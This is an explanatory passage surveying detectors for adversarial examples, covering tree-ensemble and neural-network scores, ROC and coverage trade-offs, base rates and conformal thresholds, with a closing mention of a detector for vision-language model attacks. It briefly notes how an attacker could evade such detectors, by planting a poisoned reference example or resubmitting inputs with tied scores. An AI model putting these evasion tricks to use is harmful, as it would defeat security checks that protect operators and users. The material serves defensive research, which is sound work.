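A smaller reference set makes the search even faster. In the 2023 paper, Devos and colleagues drew random subsets of the correctly classified training examples and recomputed the scores for XGBoost on three datasets. The ROC AUC stayed almost the same, declining slightly at the smallest size, 10% of the full set. For ijcnn1, the time fell in proportion to the number of examples. For covtype, it fell more than proportionally: a 10% subset cut the time by 97% and barely affected detection. The researchers attribute the extra speedup to the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. This is plausible, because the full table for covtype is about 33 megabytes and the 10% subset only 3.3.

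Changing the reference set requires a new threshold but no retraining of the ensemble. Removing reference examples can raise an OC-score but never lower it. In the example with five trees, dropping (3, 1, 2, 2, 5) raises the normal input's score from 1 to 2 and leaves the attacked input's score at 3. If the scores of normal inputs and attacks rise together, the ROC AUC may hardly change, but an operator who keeps the old threshold will refuse more normal inputs.

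A poisoner could lower an input's score by adding examples to the reference set. The score depends only on the nearest reference example, so a single planted example with the output configuration (3, 4, 2, 6, 1) would reduce the attacked input's score from 3 to 0.

The search is too slow for some uses. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani wanted to protect intrusion detectors in cars, where a new message can arrive every 0.112 milliseconds. With 254 trees, the OC-score took an average of 6.3 milliseconds per message on one dataset and 31.5 on another. Even cutting these times by 97% would leave about 0.19 and 0.95 milliseconds, both longer than the gap between messages. They also tried faster, approximate search methods, but these flagged too many normal messages. Approximate search can miss the nearest reference example, which raises the score just as deleting that example would.

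They eventually replaced the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained it on the output configurations in the reference set, and it flags configurations that it reproduces badly. The average time fell to 0.074 and 0.056 milliseconds and the detection results barely changed, but building the detector took between 21 and 199 minutes.

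## How are outlier and coverage scores computed inside a neural network?

A detector can use a neural network's activations much as it uses the leaves of a decision tree. It records the activations of the training examples, usually in the last hidden layer (the one just before the output), and checks whether a new input's activations are typical of the class the network predicts. Two photographs of cats may have very different pixels and still produce similar activations, so distances in this layer are more relevant to the classification task than distances between raw inputs.

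Suppose the lender replaces the tree ensemble with a network whose last hidden layer has two neurons. Eight training examples produce these activations:

| Class | Activations of the training examples |
|---|---|
| Repayment | (4, 2), (8, 2), (6, 1), (6, 3) |
| Default | (4, 9), (8, 9), (6, 8), (6, 10) |

The network predicts repayment for two new applications, a normal one with activations (9, 2) and an adversarial example with activations (6, 5). Both are at a distance of 3 from the mean of the repayment class, (6, 2), so a detector that used only this distance could not separate them.

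The experiments in this section mostly use a few attacks on image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇J), where J measures the network's error and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the adversarial example closest to the original image, and the Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to balance keeping the change small against making the network give the intended wrong answer.

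### Kernel density

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) estimated how densely the training examples of the predicted class surround an input's activations. Write φ(x) for the activations in the last hidden layer and X_t for the training examples of the predicted class t. The density is

KD(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over all xᵢ in X_t.

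A training example adds almost 1 to the sum if its activations are close to those of x, and almost 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly this contribution falls with distance. With σ = 2, the density is 0.24 for the normal application and 0.12 for the adversarial example. The detector score is the negative logarithm of the density, here 1.44 and 2.15, so a higher score is more suspicious.

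The score works best when an adversarial example moves away from the correct class without getting close to the training examples of the wrong one. Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through the steps of BIM and saw the density fall for the correct class and rise for the wrong class. An adversarial example that gets close enough to the wrong class will therefore get a normal score.

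For such cases they also measured uncertainty. They ran each input through the network 50 times, switching off a random set of neurons each time (dropout), and measured how much the outputs varied. The two measures complemented each other on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. When BIM stopped at the first wrong prediction, uncertainty rose for 83% of the images and density fell for 76%. When BIM continued well past that point, uncertainty rose for only 4%, but density fell for 99%.

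A logistic regression combined the density and the uncertainty into one score. Its ROC AUC over all attacks was 0.86 on CIFAR-10, 0.93 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 0.90 on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The images the detector had to accept included copies with random noise about as large as the attacks' changes, so detecting that an image had been changed was not enough. But the researchers fitted the regression to adversarial examples from the same attacks they used in the test. In their abstract they call the method oblivious to the attack algorithm, which is true of the density and the uncertainty but not of the weights that combine them.

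### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score that depends on how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many neighbours if the data fill a flat sheet evenly, and eight times as many if they fill a solid. The number of neighbours therefore grows as the radius raised to the power 2 or 3, and this exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

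Let r₁, …, r_k be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours among normal examples, in order. The estimate is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹.

When all k neighbours are at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are close to 0 and the LID is large. The detector relies on this happening more often with adversarial examples. With k = 4, the normal application has neighbours at distances 1, 3.2, 3.2 and 5, so its LID is 1.6. The adversarial example has neighbours at 2, 3, 3.6 and 3.6, so its LID is 5.2. The true dimensionality of two activations is at most 2, so 5.2 is too high. Four neighbours are too few for an accurate estimate, but the adversarial example still gets the higher score.

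Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compared the LID score with their own. Their supplement prints the LID formula without the exponent −1, which would reverse the order of the scores. To limit computation, they searched for neighbours within batches of 100 examples, and they tried values of k from 10 to 90. They calculated the LID at several layers and combined the results with a logistic regression, again fitted to known attacks.

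An attacker without access to the network may build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they also fool the target. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective against these transferred attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is a serious gap because such an attacker needs less access than those in the original tests.

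### The Mahalanobis score

Kernel density and LID use ordinary distances, which treat all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance counts a difference as larger if it is in a direction in which normal activations seldom vary. Lee and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. For each class c, average the activations f(xᵢ) of its N_c training examples to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Pool the deviations from the class means over all N training examples to get one shared covariance matrix, Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ, where i runs over the examples of class c.
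3. For a new input, take the squared distance to the closest class, d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The confidence score is −d(x), so d(x) is the detector score. In the lender's network, the two neurons are uncorrelated, and the shared variance is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The normal application differs from the class mean by 3 in the first neuron, so it scores 3²/2 = 4.5. The adversarial example differs by 3 in the second neuron, where such a difference is much rarer, so it scores 3²/0.5 = 18.

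| | Normal (9, 2) | Adversarial (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class mean | 3 | 3 |
| Negative log density (σ = 2) | 1.44 | 2.15 |
| LID (k = 4) | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Mahalanobis score | 4.5 | 18 |

The method treats the activations of each class as a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds lead to the same formula for class probabilities as a softmax layer, the usual output layer of a classifier. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since other distributions can lead to the same formula. With a ResNet, a common image network, assigning each CIFAR-10 image to the closest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer (94.1% compared with 93.6%). Detection, however, depends on how well the Gaussians fit at the edges of the clouds, and accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide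 to that.

Two additions improve the score. Before scoring an image, the detector changes it slightly to reduce its distance to the closest class, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. The detector also calculates the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum. This helps because earlier layers often separated DeepFool attacks from normal images better than the last layer did. The weights come from a logistic regression fitted to normal, noisy and adversarial versions of 10% of the test images.

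The best-known result is for the Carlini-Wagner attack on a ResNet. The introduction of the 2018 paper reports that, with 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images accepted, the detection rate rose from 82.9% with LID to 95.8% with the Mahalanobis score. The results section gives 82.2% and 95.8% for the same comparison but labels them ROC AUC, so the figures in the introduction are probably AUC values too.

ROC AUC and detection rate can differ a lot. In another test in the paper, on telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the Mahalanobis score without its two additions had an ROC AUC of 0.939 but caught only 54.5% of the house numbers at 95% coverage. If the scores of normal inputs and attacks followed bell curves of equal width, the ROC AUCs of 0.822 for LID and 0.958 for the Mahalanobis score would correspond to detection rates of about 37% and 79% at that coverage. The Mahalanobis score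 would still clearly improve on LID, but it would miss about a fifth of the attacks, rather than the twenty-fifth one would get by reading its ROC AUC as a detection rate.

Lee and colleagues also fitted the weights to FGSM alone and then tested the detectors on other attacks. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ROC AUC of the Mahalanobis score fell only from 0.958 to 0.939 on Carlini-Wagner, but from 0.916 to 0.781 on DeepFool. A combination of kernel density and the network's confidence did much worse. With a DenseNet, another type of image network, its ROC AUC on BIM was 0.968 when fitted to BIM and 0.031 when fitted to FGSM. The second figure means that almost every attack looked less suspicious than almost every normal image. A likely reason is that the network had low confidence on FGSM images but very high confidence on BIM images, so the regression had learned to treat high confidence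 as a sign of a normal image.

### An extra class for outliers

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an extra class to a network's output, generated adversarial examples, and trained the network to put them in that class. At test time, the system flags any input that the network assigns to the extra class. An operator could also use the probability of this class as a detector score, which would give a choice of operating points.

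They tested this on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. On two of the three datasets, the network put more than 80% of adversarial examples in the extra class. On the third it rarely did, but an attacker then needed changes 150% larger to fool it. Some examples with small changes were not put in the extra class, but the network assigned them to their correct class, so those attacks failed too.

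This approach requires retraining the model, which the other detectors avoid. It also depends more heavily on known attacks than they do:

| Method | What comes from normal data | What comes from known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density alone | Density of each class | Nothing |
| Density with uncertainty | Density of each class | Weights of the two measures |
| LID | Distances to neighbours | Weights of the layers, choice of k |
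| Mahalanobis | Class means, shared covariance | Weights of the layers, size of the small change |
| Outlier class | The ordinary classes | The entire extra class |

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, tested how well LID and the Mahalanobis score work without training on known attacks. They replaced the logistic regression with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data only, and limited the detectors to about 400 normal images. Across five attacks, three networks and two datasets, the ROC AUC was between 0.47 and 0.60 for LID and between 0.50 and 0.60 for the Mahalanobis score, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

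The small number of images explains much of the Mahalanobis result. The last hidden layer of their ResNets has 512 activations, and a 512-dimensional covariance matrix estimated from 400 examples has no inverse, so step 3 fails without some correction. With ten times as many normal images from CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score's ROC AUC rose to between 0.83 and 0.90, while LID's stayed between 0.49 and 0.58. The Mahalanobis score can therefore work fairly well without known attacks if it has enough normal data. Drenkow and colleagues had altered both older methods and were promoting a rival detector, which scored between 0.96 and 0.97 in the larger test.

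### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, the measure borrowed from software testing, rests on the idea that parts of a network that no test has exercised may contain undiscovered faults. For a set of inputs T, a network with N neurons and an activation threshold t, it is

NC(T) = (number of neurons that at least one input in T activates above t) / N.

Finer measures start by recording the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data:

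- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of all kN sections that the inputs reach.
- Boundary coverage gives the share that they reach of the 2N regions below and above these ranges.
- Strong activation coverage considers only the N regions above the ranges.

These measures describe sets of inputs, but a detector can also calculate them for a single input. Drenkow and colleagues list neuron coverage among the approaches that might separate normal inputs from adversarial ones. A single input reaches at most one section of each neuron's training range. If a share u of its activations fall outside those ranges, its k-multisection coverage is (1 − u)/k and its boundary coverage is u/2. For any k, both depend only on u, so they rank inputs in opposite orders.

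In the lender's network, the normal application and the adversarial example each activate both neurons above a threshold of 1, so each has a neuron coverage of 100%. The training ranges are 4 to 8 for the first neuron and 1 to 10 for the second. The normal application's activation in the first neuron is 9, outside its range, while both of the adversarial example's activations are within range. A detector based on boundary coverage would therefore flag the normal application and accept the adversarial example.

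The weakness is general, although the example is contrived. Neuron coverage considers each neuron separately, but the adversarial example is unusual only in its combination of activations. No repayment example in the training data has both a 6 in the first neuron and a 5 in the second. The OC-score avoids this problem in tree ensembles by comparing whole output configurations instead of single leaves.

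The same weakness casts doubt on neuron coverage as a guide to faults. A wrong prediction also depends on a combination of activations, and a few varied inputs may activate every neuron without causing an error. Adding adversarial examples to a test set may raise its coverage, but so may adding other unusual inputs. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim and colleagues (2018) made the related complaint that evaluations of earlier coverage criteria had concentrated on showing that the criteria correlated with adversarial examples, and had neglected whether they were useful for actual testing.

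### Surprise adequacy

Kim and colleagues proposed measuring surprise, which is how much a network's behaviour on an input differs from its behaviour on the training data. A good test input should be surprising, but not so surprising that it is unrelated to the task. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two forms of the measure, one based on likelihood and one on distance.

The likelihood form is the negative logarithm of a kernel density estimate:

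LSA(x) = −log[(1/|X_t|) Σ K(φ(x) − φ(xᵢ))], summed over all xᵢ in X_t.

Here K is the kernel, a function that gets smaller as the difference grows. If K is Gaussian, this is the density score of Feinman and colleagues, apart from a constant and the choice of layer and bandwidth, so their results apply here fairly directly. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a lower density than its original in 70% of cases with FGSM and in between 76% and 99% with the other attacks.

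The distance form needs no bandwidth:

1. Find the training example x_a of the predicted class whose activations are closest to those of x, and call the distance a.
2. Starting from x_a, find the closest training example of any other class, and call the distance b.
3. The score is DSA(x) = a / b.

The normal application scores 0.16 because it is at a distance of 1 from (8, 2), which is 6.3 from the closest example of a default. The adversarial example scores 0.40 because it is at a distance of 2 from (6, 3), which is 5 from the closest default. Like the OC-score, a is the distance to the nearest reference example of the predicted class. Dividing by b raises the score where the classes are close together, because a small move there can be enough to change the prediction.

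A tester turns surprise into a coverage measure by dividing the range of scores into sections and calculating the share of sections that a test set reaches. The main published result is also about testing rather than detection. Kim and colleagues improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5% by choosing inputs according to their surprise and retraining on them. *Machine Learning Testing* suggests that the scores could be used to detect attacks, but calls for more research into how surprise relates to adversarial examples and to natural errors.

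### Density and coverage of a batch

The scores so far apply to one input at a time, but an attack can be easier to notice in a group of inputs. Grosse and colleagues used a statistical test to compare a group with the training data and found that 50 adversarial examples were enough to show a difference. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022) adopted two measures, density and coverage, from research on image generators. This third kind of coverage is unrelated to neuron coverage or the share of normal inputs accepted.

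Draw a sphere around each of the S training examples, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour. For a batch of B inputs,

density = (number of pairs of an input and a sphere that contains it) / (kB),

coverage = (number of spheres that contain at least one input) / S.

A batch of normal inputs should have a density close to 1, but its coverage depends on the size of the batch. On MNIST, with k = 5, about 67,900 training images and 2,100 new ones, each sphere should contain 5 × 2,100 / 67,900 ≈ 0.155 new images on average. If the new images fall at random, a fraction 1 − e^(−0.155) ≈ 0.14 of the spheres will contain at least one. Venkatesh and Steinbach measured a coverage of 0.14. A coverage score is therefore only meaningful when compared with a reference value for a batch of the same size.

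They then mixed adversarial examples into the normal images. The attack was the boundary attack, a black-box method that needs only the predicted labels, and two of the datasets came from medicine:

| Adversarial share of the batch | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density, handwritten digits | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Density, tissue images | 0.83 | 3.00 | 4.92 | 7.91 |
| Density, abdominal scans | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.86 | 2.29 |
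| Coverage, handwritten digits | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Coverage, tissue images | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Coverage, abdominal scans | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The researchers conclude that the measures can flag a batch when at least a quarter of it is adversarial, but they tried no smaller share. Density is an average over the batch, so its value at smaller shares is easy to estimate. For handwritten digits, a 10% share would lower the density to about 0.92, which would be hard to notice because normal batches of various sizes had densities between 0.9 and 1.1. For tissue images, the density rises by about 0.09 for each percentage point of adversarial images, so a much smaller share might be detectable.

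More awkwardly, attacks lowered the density for handwritten digits but raised it for the medical images, so an operator would have to flag deviations in both directions. The figures in the table also come from raw pixels. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the comparison with activations from the last layer and again found a visible difference between normal and adversarial batches, but they did not set a threshold or measure how many normal batches it would flag. Even after a correct alarm, the operator would have to work out which inputs in the batch were adversarial.

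### Sixteen detectors on the same attacks

Most of these studies tested a new score on attacks the researchers chose themselves. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) instead tested 16 existing detectors on a common set of attacks. Most of these detectors were designed to spot out-of-distribution inputs, such as a photograph of an object the network never learned to recognise. All 16 work on a trained network without retraining it. Some use activations from the hidden layers, and others use only the final outputs or probabilities.

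Lorenz and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD, which produces adversarial patches. On the CIFAR datasets, FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. PGD and DeepFool fooled the CIFAR-10 network, an 18-layer ResNet, almost every time. Masked PGD succeeded 68% of the time and FGSM 59%.

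The study reports the share of attacks that a detector accepts when it also accepts 95% of normal images. Subtracting this share from 100% gives the detection rate at 95% coverage. These are the rates on CIFAR-10 for five of the detectors:

| Detector | Basis of the score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | Mahalanobis distance | 52% | 36% | 46% | 22% |
| RMDS | Variant of the Mahalanobis distance | 51% | 32% | 57% | 23% |
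| KNN | Distance to nearest neighbours | 35% | 39% | 61% | 24% |
| MSP | Highest class probability | 0.7% | 33% | 60% | 17% |
| SCALE | Rescaled activations | 0.3% | 14% | 33% | 12% |

None of the 16 detectors caught more than 61% of the images from any attack on CIFAR-10. Against PGD, the 13 detectors other than MDS, RMDS and KNN each caught less than 9%. Of those 13, 11 had an ROC AUC below 0.5, which means that they scored a PGD image as more normal than a normal image more often than not.

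MSP flags an input when the network's highest class probability is low. It shows the same pattern as ambiguity did on tree ensembles. It caught 60% of DeepFool attacks, which stop near the decision boundary, but almost no PGD attacks, which continue past it. SCALE was the newest of the 16 detectors and among the worst against PGD, so progress in detecting out-of-distribution inputs had not carried over to detecting attacks.

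On the full ImageNet dataset, with a 50-layer ResNet, MDS had an ROC AUC of 0.9995 against PGD and 0.90 against masked PGD, but only 0.53 against FGSM and 0.49 against DeepFool. RMDS reached 0.95 against PGD and 0.73 against FGSM, but 0.51 against masked PGD. Lorenz and colleagues credit both detectors with partial success against FGSM, PGD and masked PGD. Between them, the detectors had some success against all three attacks, but MDS was close to guessing on FGSM and RMDS was close to guessing on masked PGD.

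For DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues measured an ROC AUC of 0.80 for MDS. The original Mahalanobis paper, by Lee and colleagues, had reported 0.92 with layer weights fitted to DeepFool and 0.78 with weights fitted only to FGSM. The comparison is rough because the networks and attack settings differ, but 0.80 is much closer to the original result with weights fitted without DeepFool.

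## What does detection rate plotted against coverage show?

To see every trade-off a detector offers, researchers plot its detection rate against its coverage at every threshold. Write S for the detector score of a random input and t for the threshold:

C(t) = P(S ≤ t) for normal inputs, D(t) = P(S > t) for adversarial examples.

The plot has coverage C(t) on the horizontal axis and detection rate D(t) on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the top left corner, where the system flags everything, to the bottom right, where it accepts everything. A perfect detector's curve passes through the top right corner. A detector that scores inputs at random follows the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

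Suppose ten normal inputs have the scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and five adversarial examples have the scores 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The system flags scores above the threshold:

| Threshold | Normal inputs accepted | Coverage | Adversarial examples flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
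| 3 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

On these scores, there is no reason to choose a threshold of 0, 2 or 5, because for each of these another threshold does better on one rate and no worse on the other. The choice among 1, 3, 4 and 6 depends on how the operator weighs a missed attack against a refused customer.

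The better-known ROC curve plots the same detection rate against the false positive rate, which is 1 − C(t). Replacing C with 1 − C flips the plot from left to right, so the area under the curve, called the ROC AUC, stays the same. It is easiest to calculate from pairs of one adversarial example and one normal input. The worked example has 5 × 10 = 50 such pairs. The adversarial example has the higher score in 42 pairs and the same score in 3, so counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (42 + 1.5)/50 = 0.87.

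In the 2022 preprint, Devos and colleagues draw one curve per detector for each dataset and type of ensemble. Each curve is an average over the three attack strengths, which can hide large differences between them. An average detection rate of 60% could mean 60% at every strength, or 100%, 80% and 0%. An attacker who knew that the ambiguity detector misses the strongest attacks on the phoneme dataset would use those attacks every time.

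### Ties

If no two inputs have the same score, the curve is a staircase, with a vertical step for each adversarial example and a horizontal step for each normal input. Tied scores produce diagonal segments, as *ROC Curves and AUC* explains. In the example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 flags two more normal inputs and one more adversarial example at once, so a diagonal joins (0.7, 0.8) and (0.5, 1.0).

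The treatment of ties also affects the AUC. *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise* gives the AUC as the probability that a positive example scores strictly higher than a negative one. Ties get no credit under this formula, so the example would have an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.90 if ties got full credit. The choice makes no difference for a continuous score, but it can matter for the OC-score, which is a whole number. The preprint's ensembles for phoneme have 20 trees, so thousands of test inputs share at most 21 different scores. Two programs that treat ties differently could report different AUCs for the same scores.

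An operator can reach any point on a diagonal by flagging some of the tied inputs at random. Suppose again that 92% of normal inputs have an OC-score of 3 or less and 97% have 4 or less. Flagging every input that scores above 4, and 40% of those that score exactly 4, gives a coverage of 92% + 0.6 × 5% = 95%. But an attacker whose input scores 4 can keep submitting it until the system accepts it, so it is probably safer to settle for a coverage of 92% or 97%.

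### When two curves cross

A detector whose curve is above another's everywhere has a higher detection rate at every coverage and a higher AUC. If the curves cross, the detector with the higher AUC can be the worse one at the coverages operators would use, because the AUC is the average detection rate over all coverages from 0% to 100%. That average gives 10% coverage the same weight as 95%, although hardly any operator would accept a detector that refuses nine in ten normal inputs.

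In an invented example, detector A scores every attack like the most unusual tenth of normal inputs. Its detection rate is 100% up to 90% coverage, then falls linearly to zero at 100% coverage. Detector B scores 70% of attacks above every normal input and the other 30% like normal inputs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Detection rate at 90% coverage | 100% | 73% |
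| Detection rate at 95% coverage | 50% | 72% |
| Detection rate at 99% coverage | 10% | 70% |
| Average detection rate, coverage 80–100% | 75% | 73% |
| Average detection rate, coverage 95–100% | 25% | 71% |

The curves cross at about 93% coverage. An operator who needs 95% or 99% coverage should choose detector B, despite its much lower AUC.

The last two rows come from the partial area, which is the area under only part of the curve, divided by the width of that part to give an average detection rate. This leaves out coverages that nobody would use, but the result depends on where the part starts. When it starts at 80% coverage, detector A's average is still slightly higher.

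The detection rate at a fixed coverage is more directly relevant to the operator, but it depends on a few extreme scores. With 2,500 normal test inputs, the 25 highest scores determine the threshold for 99% coverage, so a fair comparison needs error bands on the curve. Researchers should also fix the coverage before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick the coverage at which their own detector looks best.

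In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), the ranking of detectors depends on the measure. The paper proposes a detector called JTLA and compares it with older ones, including Odds. Its main measure is average precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, averaged over all detection rates. For one attack on photographs of house numbers, Odds had the higher average precision. But when the researchers compared partial areas for coverages above 80%, JTLA was ahead on attacks with small changes, which they consider more realistic and harder to detect. The change of measure favours the researchers' own detector, and 80% is a low coverage for most uses, so a comparison at 95% would be more informative.

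### Rare attacks

Neither coverage nor detection rate depends on how common attacks are. Precision does. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)(1 − C)).

If a detector has 95% coverage and a 90% detection rate, and one input in a thousand is adversarial, then among a million inputs it flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged inputs, or about 1.8%, are adversarial, so a flag is very weak evidence of an attack. The detector is still useful, because attacks make up about one in 9,500 accepted inputs, compared with one in 1,000 of all inputs.

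Whether this matters depends on what happens to flagged inputs. If the system refuses them, the harm is the 5% loss of coverage, which the curve already shows. If a person spends a minute checking each one, finding the 900 attacks takes almost 850 hours. In work on intrusion detection, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani warn of alert fatigue, where too many false alerts overwhelm security analysts and slow their response. Along with each "attack" or "benign" verdict, their detector estimates whether someone tried to evade detection. The resulting four labels help analysts decide what to look at first, but they don't remove the false alerts.

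In a preprint from KU Leuven, Devos and colleagues varied the ratio of normal to adversarial inputs. They reused the adversarial examples from their main tests and drew random test sets with between one and ten normal inputs per attack. The most balanced set had 500 of each, and the least balanced had 2,500 normal inputs and 250 attacks. They repeated this five times in each fold. The AUC of the OC-score stayed fairly stable on all eight datasets and all three types of ensemble.

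This is what one would expect. The AUC compares one random attack with one random normal input, so drawing fewer attacks from the same pool makes the estimate noisier without changing what it estimates. The experiment is a useful check on the calculation, but it doesn't address the base-rate problem, because the AUC stays the same while precision collapses. With a detection rate of 90%, precision changes as follows:

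| Normal inputs per attack | Precision at 95% coverage | Precision at 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 64% | 90% |
| 100 | 15% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% |

Even within the range that the preprint tested, precision at 95% coverage falls by almost a third. For half of the flags to be correct with 1,000 normal inputs per attack, the detector would need about 99.9% coverage at the same detection rate. Average precision depends on the mix of normal and adversarial inputs, so a value from a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance in a system that attackers rarely target.

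### Setting the threshold with normal inputs alone

The curve shows what each threshold would do on the test set, but an operator usually has no sample of future attacks to draw it from. In one of the 2023 tests, Devos and colleagues used each detector's median score as its threshold, which made sense because exactly half of the test inputs were adversarial. An operator who flagged the higher-scoring half of real traffic, where attacks are rare, would refuse about half of all normal inputs.

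It is better to choose a coverage and find the threshold from normal inputs, as Zaro did. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to do this that works with any detector score:

1. Set aside n normal inputs for calibration. They must play no part in training the model or building the detector, and they should include inputs that the model misclassifies.
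2. Compute their scores s₁, …, sₙ.
3. For a new input x with score S(x), count the calibration scores that are at least as high and calculate p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).
4. Flag x if p(x) ≤ α, where 1 − α is the coverage the operator wants.

p(x) is a conformal p-value. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the system flags x if at most four calibration scores are at least as high as its own. If x is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and being flagged, whatever the model or scoring function.

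The method guarantees that the probability of flagging a normal input is at most α. If there are no ties, the probability is also at least ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down, according to *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025). Coverage therefore stays close to the target of 1 − α unless n is small. With the ten normal scores from the first example, even an attack that scores 8 has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, so the system could never flag anything at α = 0.05. To flag anything, the system needs at least 19 calibration inputs for a coverage target of 95%, and at least 99 for a target of 99%. With a whole-number score, ties can push coverage above the target.

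The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the calibration inputs and the new normal input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. For any one set, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 2%, this is Beta(2, 99). The average is 1.98%, but about one operator in five would have a rate above 3%, and about one in 27 would have a rate above 5%. More calibration data reduces this variation, but slowly when the target is strict. Bates and colleagues point out that with a 1% target and 1,600 calibration inputs, a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible.

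An operator who wants more certainty can aim for a higher coverage than needed. With 100 calibration inputs, aiming for 98% makes it about 96% certain that the true coverage is at least 95%. Bates and colleagues developed corrected p-values that provide this kind of assurance for all thresholds at once. In their example with 1,000 calibration inputs, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Both methods flag fewer inputs and probably miss more attacks.

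Like Zaro's thresholds, conformal p-values don't guarantee any particular detection rate. The chance that an input is adversarial depends on how common attacks are, so a p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean that the chance is 98%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit the share of false alarms among flagged inputs, but it can require a very large calibration set when attacks are rare. It takes a batch of m inputs, sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged is at most α, on average over calibration sets. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains one attack and the operator tolerates a share of 10%. For the procedure to flag only the attack, the attack's p-value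 must be at most 0.0001. This requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and with exactly that many, the attack must score higher than all of them.

### When normal inputs change

If normal inputs start to differ from the calibration inputs, the two are no longer exchangeable and the coverage guarantee can fail. In the first example, a threshold of 4 gives 90% coverage. If every normal score rises by 1, perhaps because customers' habits have changed, the same threshold gives 80%, and if every score rises by 2, it gives 70%.

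*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that protects a vision-language model, which takes images and text and responds in text. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the model's activations with only a few of its 32,768 internal features active at a time. The researchers compare clean and adversarial images to find the 256 features most associated with attacks. The detector's score is the average number of these features active per part of the image.

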